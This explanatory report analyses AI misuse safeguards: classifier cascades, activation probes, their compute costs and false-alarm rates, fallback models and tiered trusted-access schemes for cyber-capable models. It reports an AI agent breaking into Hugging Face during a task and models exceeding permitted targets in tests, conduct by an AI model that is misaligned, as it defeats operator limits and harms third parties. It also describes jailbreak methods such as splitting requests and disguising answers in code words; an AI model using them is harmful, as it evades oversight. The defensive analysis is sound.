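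One published scheme concerns El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a Pacific climate cycle that affects rainfall around the world. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN bodies and other aid organisations, drew it up after the El Niño of 2015–16. Warnings had begun in late 2014, but in many cases agencies stepped up their work only months after forecasters had confirmed the event. IASC's *Inter-Agency SOPs for Early Action to El Niño/La Niña Episodes* (2018) sets out three phases, with larger investments as an event becomes more likely:

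- **Above a 55% chance:** experts identify the countries at highest risk, and those countries begin planning.
- **At a 75% chance:** agencies update the list and, if the expected effects are serious enough, coordinate fundraising and public information.
- **Once forecasters declare an event:** agencies take further steps before the worst effects arrive, which can be several months later.

Each high-risk country sets its own triggers for the later phases. Suggested measures for shelter and protection range from appointing people to monitor risks in the first phase to stocking emergency shelter materials in the second. If forecasts for a country conflict or the signal is weak, the experts should generally keep it on the list as a precaution, much as a developer takes precautions when it cannot rule out a capability. The experts end the global call for early action if the chance of an event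 falls below 55% for two months in a row.

The scheme supports requiring stronger evidence for more expensive measures, but it does not show agencies acting on very weak evidence. IASC chose a threshold of 55% because an event followed nearly every time the forecast reached that level between 2004 and 2016, which was not true at 50%. IASC also describes many of the early steps as "no regrets", meaning they do more good than harm even if the event never happens. A classifier that blocks legitimate biology research does not meet that standard.

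*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) argues that a flood drill can make sense at a low probability of flooding, because little is lost if no flood comes, but that an evacuation cannot. In 1995, about 200,000 people in the Netherlands left their homes because dykes might fail, but the dykes held. The paper also describes a British pilot that alerted emergency services at a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of extreme rainfall. In the areas studied, flooding followed 9 of 36 alerts at the lowest level. Emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct, they could do little more than raise awareness.

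Their rule for choosing measures includes the extra burdens of acting in vain, such as damage to an agency's reputation or the work of returning supplies to storage. They warn that these burdens, which raise the threshold as K does for an AI safeguard, could outweigh the benefits of acting. Acting in vain is common. The IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, had activated five simplified early-action plans by June 2025, and the hazard occurred in only three cases.

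An agency can limit this cost by acting in two stages. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* describes a flood pilot in Nepal in which the first trigger released only a small percentage of the money, to get agencies ready. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* found in an idealised case that an uncertain early forecast can become valuable if a more reliable one can trigger a second action later. A developer could similarly begin with monitoring and add stricter safeguards when its test results arrive.

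Agencies do not always set their triggers by the basic formula. An earlier scheme for typhoons in the Philippines, described by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, had triggers ranging from a 95% chance of losing at least 5,000 houses to a 50% chance of losing 80,000. The required probability was lower for the larger loss, but not nearly as low as the formula allows. Under the formula, if a 95% chance of losing 5,000 houses justifies the spending, so does a 6% chance of losing 80,000. One possible reason for the caution is that money spent preparing for an unlikely loss is not available for the next typhoon.

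OCHA's current *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) has a readiness trigger three to seven days before forecast landfall and a main trigger that forecasts must meet at least three days before it. OCHA expects conditions to meet the readiness trigger about once in 5.7 years and the main trigger once in 3.4 years. The readiness trigger is met less often apparently because it requires a forecast of an exceptionally strong storm.

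An aid agency also learns by the end of the season whether the storm arrived, and then has little reason to continue its emergency preparations. AI tests may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, and that doubt can last for as long as the model is in use. A developer therefore needs an explicit rule for ending a temporary safeguard even more than an aid agency does.

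## Classifiers and monitoring: how they work and what they cost to run

The main drawbacks of a classifier are the computing power it uses and the legitimate requests it blocks. Anthropic has published figures for both since January 2025, and the first were not especially low.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

A developer first writes a document describing what the classifier should block, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The constitution in that paper lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list is essential for limiting false alarms.

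A language model then turns the rules into training examples. The researchers used a model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added ordinary harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

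The first version used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the system stopped the answer. Users could still watch an answer appear word by word, because the classifier didn't need the complete answer first.

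Setting that level means deciding how many false alarms to accept. Sharma and colleagues chose the levels that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The tightest limit allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer chats. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

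### What the first system cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known security result comes from the more expensive one, a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained such a method, even when the answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was of little use as a product.

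The second version had smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless categories, and covered only chemical weapons. It needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so, and one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

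The burden also depends on how much the classifier covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, about 1.74% of production traffic set off false alarms. Nearly a quarter more compute is also a lot for a safeguard that has to run on every request, including harmless ones.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for ways around the earlier design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier that saw only the answer did not flag it. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74%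 to 32% under one trick and to 49% under another. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce capability less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. Attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the original pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

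### Escalating instead of refusing

If a classifier refuses everything it flags, its developer has to make it flag very little, or users will face constant refusals. A small, cheap classifier is less accurate, so it would miss many attacks if it flagged so little. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. If the second classifier clears the exchange, the user still gets an answer, and the first classifier's mistake has used only a little extra computing.

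In the final version of the system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the first stage escalated would have blocked about 110 times as much traffic.

The first stage also needs to be over-sensitive, because the second stage never examines what the first one lets through. If the first stage misses a fifth of attacks, the cascade can catch at most four-fifths of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

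The running cost of a cascade is

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of checking all traffic with the first stage, c₂ is the cost of checking all traffic with the second, and r is the share escalated. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

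This cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which alone was three times cheaper than its predecessor. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

### Reading the model's activations

Since most of the remaining cost lay in the first stage, the researchers replaced that stage with a linear probe. A probe does not process the text again. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it handles each token:

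probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe learns in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

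A single odd token could trigger such a probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave the most weight to the points where its harm scores were highest. This weighting lets the probe learn that a harmful answer may open harmlessly, while penalising it heavily for giving harmless text a high score.

The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for escalated exchanges, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In the researchers' tests, this combination stopped more attacks than two external classifiers together. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

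When the first stage costs almost nothing, nearly all the added cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic it escalates. The formula then gives 0.055 instead of 0.43, an eightfold saving, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. A developer has to train a new probe for each model because each model has its own activations. But little of the set-up cost recurs, since training a probe is quick and the rules and most of the data can be reused.

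### How large the savings were

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The table also lists how many high-risk vulnerabilities attackers found in each one and how many attempts they made.

| System | Compute overhead, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
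| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises a 40-fold saving, measured against the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving over the last generation is about 29-fold. The last-generation baseline is a later implementation of the two-classifier design, so neither ratio is an exact comparison with the system of January 2025.

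Anthropic estimates the final system's compute overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, though the researchers ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This percentage depends on the protected model, because the same external classifier adds a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute. Even so, if compute were a classifier's only cost, a fall in overhead from 23.7% to about 1% would cut the action threshold by a factor of more than 20.

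Refusals have fallen less. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers examined real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, using the 2025 figure of 0.38%. Measured against the table's baseline of 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. Even so, a service with millions of users would refuse many queries at a rate of one in 2,000.

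### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Paid testers, who could earn up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They tried to get it to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

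Under these definitions, the headline result would not count an attack that extracted five detailed answers. There are also too few vulnerabilities to show that the final system is more secure than the others. At the cascade's rate of discovery, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is unsurprising. At the previous generation's rate, they would find an average of 3.7, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the payments and half of the questions after testing the exchange classifier. The evidence is consistent with the system becoming much cheaper to run without becoming easier to break, which is enough for the argument about cost.

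It is weaker evidence about the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Paid testers had found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Faults in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier ineffective. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to rely on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

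### Costs and false alarms at other developers

Google DeepMind researchers reached similar conclusions about cost when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They note that monitoring every exchange with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running the service. Their best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

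False alarms were much more common for people who work in security. The table shows the error rates of the researchers' chosen probe and of Flash, used as a classifier, on different kinds of request.

| Type of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security requests, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless longer security conversations, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
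| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues chose this balance deliberately. When they set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security request and ten times as bad as a missed attack, reasoning that real attacks are very rare compared with ordinary requests. As a result, most users will never notice the classifier, but a security researcher may run into it every week. An average over all traffic, such as Anthropic's 0.05%, doesn't show this kind of difference.

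Their probes also show that a cheap method can fail when conditions change. A linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs because it averaged its score over as many as a million tokens, so a short harmful passage barely moved the average. Using the highest score from any short stretch of text instead cut the miss rate to 3%. Another option was to train the probe directly on long inputs, but this makes training 22 times as expensive.

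OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak. But Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% of compute, so some kinds of monitoring still use far more than 1%.

### Monitoring after the answer

A developer can also store exchanges and check them later. Delayed monitoring comes too late to block a harmful answer, but it doesn't slow the service or interrupt anybody's work. The developer can sample the traffic, use a slower and more accurate model, and look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic uses delayed monitoring alongside classifiers, access controls and safety training.

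Patterns in an account's queries are useful because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts. To exclude people who were not seriously attacking their systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, a hundred times the rate in ordinary traffic. A developer that sees an account with that many refusals can investigate it, restrict or close it, and retrain the classifier on any jailbreaks the user found. Anthropic pointed out that it had done none of this during its week-long public test in 2025, which made the attackers' task easier than it would be in practice. Attackers can avoid some of these measures by spreading their attempts over many accounts.

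The developer has to keep the data for this to work. AI News reported that Anthropic requires traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers responded by withholding their confidential test questions.

Action against an account can also restrict more than the suspicious requests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its automated checks worked at the account level, so a user whose work looked suspicious could lose normal access to the model and have to verify their identity to regain it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the company planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

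### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

OpenAI sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking. With this approach, called fallback, a user whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets an answer. The only loss is the difference in quality between the two models, which can be small for a simple question and large for a difficult one.

Fallback protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards of its own. The developer therefore needs an older or smaller model that it considers safe enough for the topic. It also needs to revise the arrangement as its models improve, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out what happens to flagged requests on two of its models:

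| Flagged content | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk hacking, such as writing exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmful and harmless uses | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research tasks, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. It gave the more capable Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable's, with Opus 5 as the substitute. These products also use the cascade design. On Opus 5, a probe checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

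A false alarm can affect more than one answer, because in Anthropic's apps a conversation that falls back to the weaker model stays there until the user switches back. After the switch, the original request may set off the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. For software built on Anthropic's models, fallback is optional, and if the customer has not set it up, a flagged request is refused.

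Customers sometimes pay for refusals as well. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when the model refuses before producing any output, the company charges for biology refusals but not for cybersecurity ones. It charges for these early refusals only in categories where it measures few false alarms. The charge is meant to make large-scale attempts to get past the safeguards more expensive.

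Anthropic tells users when a conversation has switched models, which it did not always do. In June, Willison (2026) quoted the company's apology for launching Fable 5 with one set of safeguards that users could not see, which it called the wrong choice. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But users can't report the mistakes of a safeguard they can't see, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that it makes few mistakes.

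Fable 5 shows how much the same technique's effect on users can vary. At launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model would hand certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. AI News reported Anthropic's estimate that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the shadow deployment, because a session can contain many requests. But the classifiers on Fable 5 were also far broader, and Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests.

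Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company used a broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The broad one let people without biology requests use the model in the meantime. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests then fell back about 85% less often. Everyday health questions mostly got through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, which made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

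## Identity checks and staged access in place of withholding

A classifier evaluates what a user asks for, but in cybersecurity the same request can come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code. A developer that knows who is asking can offer this capability to people repairing software and refuse it to intruders, instead of having to withhold it from everyone.

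### What telling users apart is worth

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the checks reject 95% of malicious applicants but let 90% of legitimate ones use the capability. About one in 18,000 of those admitted is then malicious. Harm may still fall by much less than 95%, because the attackers who pass are probably more capable than most. An intelligence service, unlike a teenager with a stolen bank card, can set up a real company with security staff. If the 5% who pass would cause half the expected harm, the checks prevent only half of it.

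In the earlier example, the harm L was 1,000. A classifier cost 1 and prevented 60% of the harm, while withholding the model cost 100 and prevented 95%. A third option is to open the model only to approved users. If this preserves four-fifths of the model's benefits, costs 2 to run and prevents 85% of the harm, its total cost is 22, made up of the running cost and 20 in lost benefits.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the scheme | Best choice with the scheme |
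|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17% | No measure | No measure |
| 0.17% to 8.4% | Classifier | Classifier |
| 8.4% to 28% | Classifier | Staged access |
| 28% to 78% | Withholding | Staged access |
| Above 78% | Withholding | Withholding |

Staged access costs much more than a classifier and much less than withholding, so justifying it takes more evidence than a classifier and less than withholding. Its effect on safety depends on which of them it replaces. At a probability of 20%, it replaces the classifier and expected harm falls from 80 to 30. At 50%, it replaces withholding and expected harm rises from 25 to 75, although the total cost still falls.

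This depends on how well the checks work. If the scheme prevented less than about 67% of the harm, then at these costs and at every probability, either the classifier or withholding would be better.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. People who did not join got the ordinary model, and their suspicious requests were sent to a weaker one. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page and then continue higher-risk security work without interruption. Companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access that covered a whole team by default. Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. At every level, OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

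OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could examine compiled software without its source code.

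In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced work such as writing exploits. Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme, now includes Trusted Access. By the end of November, the arrangement was as follows:

| Level | Who can have it | Main requirements | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
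| Standard | Anyone with access to the models | None beyond an ordinary account | Models with their standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware security key for individuals, business check for organisations | Fewer refusals on several models, but generally not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare individual exceptions | Separate approval and single sign-on | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
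| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | Also, by default, requests from approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

### Who decides, and what they check

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key before OpenAI will verify their identity. A passkey stored on a phone does not count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy to another device. This way, a criminal who has stolen a password still can't sign in.

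OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the business version of the know-your-customer check that organisations go through. The company submits a form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, emails it a request for details. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides which tier the company may use. After approval, an administrator at the company still has to switch access on for particular employees or projects, and some users must also turn it on before making a request.

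OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its current criteria still leave it a good deal of discretion. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, but also how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Its support staff cannot tell individuals why they were rejected. Some secrecy seems hard to avoid, since a published list of warning signs would help attackers pass, but outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the criteria are fair or effective.

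### Records and revocation

Checking an applicant once gives little protection if the developer cannot see what that person does afterwards. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their requests. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' use of permissive models, especially if they reach its models through another company's platform. It generally requires them to set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

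Anthropic's equivalent scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, requires data retention so the company can look for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, it exempted organisations that already had approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention.

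OpenAI can temporarily suspend access to its cyber models when its monitoring finds enough suspicious activity. *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day suspension, which customers can appeal before it ends. If a business customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the whole business, so one employee's behaviour can interrupt everyone's work.

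Individuals can also lose their approval without any sign of misuse, for example by removing their only hardware key. They must then verify their identity again and may not get access back. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process, removed the affected Blue accounts from the scheme and told their owners to reapply. Revocation is quick, but it disrupts legitimate users when the developer has made a mistake.

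### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, which was not publicly available. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and reserved it for organisations that secure the most critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the original group at about 50, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts it at about 40.

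In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release needed safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later that month, the company released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public with very broad classifiers. Staged access had let defenders use a model of this ability while those classifiers were unfinished.

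On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that relaxed the safeguards on weaker models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos 5.1.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | A few days |
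| Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same work, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | Together with the US government |

Members of Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already used.

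The results suggest that giving a small group access to a model can preserve a large share of its benefits, because a repair to widely used software protects people who never use the model. Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the total comes from 33 reports by some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true total to be higher. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it, and a list of unrepaired vulnerabilities would help attackers if it leaked.

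### The release of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released Astra widely but held back part of what it could do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days after delaying Astra in August, the company gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model. Astra came out about a month after the pause, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, set out access for a limited set of organisations from September 3, then for paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days, with the standard safeguards for ordinary users.

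On November 5, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. Most Blue members apparently did not see fewer refusals as a result. At the end of the month, Astra still ran with its standard safeguards under Blue, though OpenAI was working to change that. The only exception was for Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval.

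OpenAI removed that exception for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra (system card dated November 17), so users need Red itself before the safeguards are loosened. An access scheme can therefore narrow as models improve, even as its membership grows.

GPT-6 Cyber had the most restricted release of the three. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributed this to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks by malicious users. OpenAI planned to extend access from the first vetted customers to all Red customers, but Red customers still needed separate approval at the end of November.

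It is unclear how much this last restriction adds to security. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. All Red organisations can already use Astra with fewer refusals. If Irregular is right, an attacker who got into Red would gain little from the extra approval except on those long tasks.

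OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in April were more alike than they seemed. OpenAI admitted thousands of people while Anthropic admitted a few dozen organisations, but most of the people OpenAI admitted got existing models with fewer interruptions. OpenAI also offered its most permissive model only to a limited group. By November, both companies had several tiers of access and reserved the most dangerous work for organisations. Google also prioritised vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

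### How much the tiers unlock

OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. These results show that OpenAI relies on Red's stricter vetting for almost all of these advanced requests. The test did not cover the more routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, so it does not measure how useful Blue is for that work.

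Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten exercises that require planning and carrying out an attack in several stages, with five attempts at each.

| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, about the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but those blocks made no difference in this test. The company concluded that it could share advanced capabilities safely with more defenders. The test supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the safeguards tighten and loosen as Anthropic intended, but it did not examine whether Anthropic admits the right people, which is what safety at the Red Team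 tier mostly depends on.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and unclear purposes

A hardware key stops a thief who has only a password, and a list of approved network addresses stops one who connects from elsewhere. Neither does much against an intruder who controls a signed-in user's computer. Members might also lend their access to others. OpenAI forbids them to resell it or build it into products for their own customers, but has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to do so. Protection under that programme depends partly on how well those companies know their customers.

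Insiders are harder to stop because OpenAI may verify an organisation without checking the identity of each employee, and it lets the organisation's administrator choose the users. A malicious employee at an approved firm therefore starts with a genuine account and a plausible reason for using it. Monitoring can still catch them, but this is harder if their job is to simulate attacks, because their legitimate work also produces many alarming requests.

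Even a perfect identity check does not establish what someone intends to do. OpenAI requires legal attestations, which deter people who fear being sued but give little protection against foreign criminals. Anthropic requires individual researchers to have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Such a record is better evidence because it takes time and skill to build, but requiring one also excludes capable newcomers. Neither company can easily confirm that a system's owner has agreed to a test.

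A model may also misbehave when its user is trustworthy. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task OpenAI had set, so identity checks on users would not have stopped them. OpenAI later built a test in which a model works on a difficult task near poorly protected services that it must leave alone. GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its permitted targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added written safety instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test itself and modelled it on a failure it already knew about.

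### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. Anyone can run a copy without an account and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps its own weights private faces a related problem if somebody else publishes a model that is nearly as good. OpenAI predicted in February that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including some with public weights.

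The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers already object that the limits on Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. The strength of their objection depends on how far the open models lag behind. L should include only the harm that the restricted model would add. Suppose attackers could cause 700 of the 1,000 in the example with open models. L then falls to 300, staged access is better than the classifier only above a probability of 28%, instead of 8.4%, and withholding is never the best choice.

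Access schemes are probably most valuable for the head start they give defenders. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use such tools at scale. If open models catch up within a few months, restricting access is worthwhile only if defenders use those months to find and repair flaws. A scheme that admits defenders slowly, or refuses many of their requests, leaves them less time to do this.

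### What a developer can undo

Widening access to a model is only partly reversible. A developer can suspend an account, raise the requirements for a tier or return the model to its standard safeguards within minutes or days, but users keep what they have already obtained from it. Someone who used the model to write a working exploit, for example, still has the exploit after losing the account, and it remains dangerous until the affected software is fixed. Developers therefore have reason to start with few users when the evidence about a model is weak.

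Narrowing access is also partly irreversible. A developer can end a delay in public release whenever it likes, but by then users have gone months without the model, and attackers may have used flaws that defenders left open while they waited.

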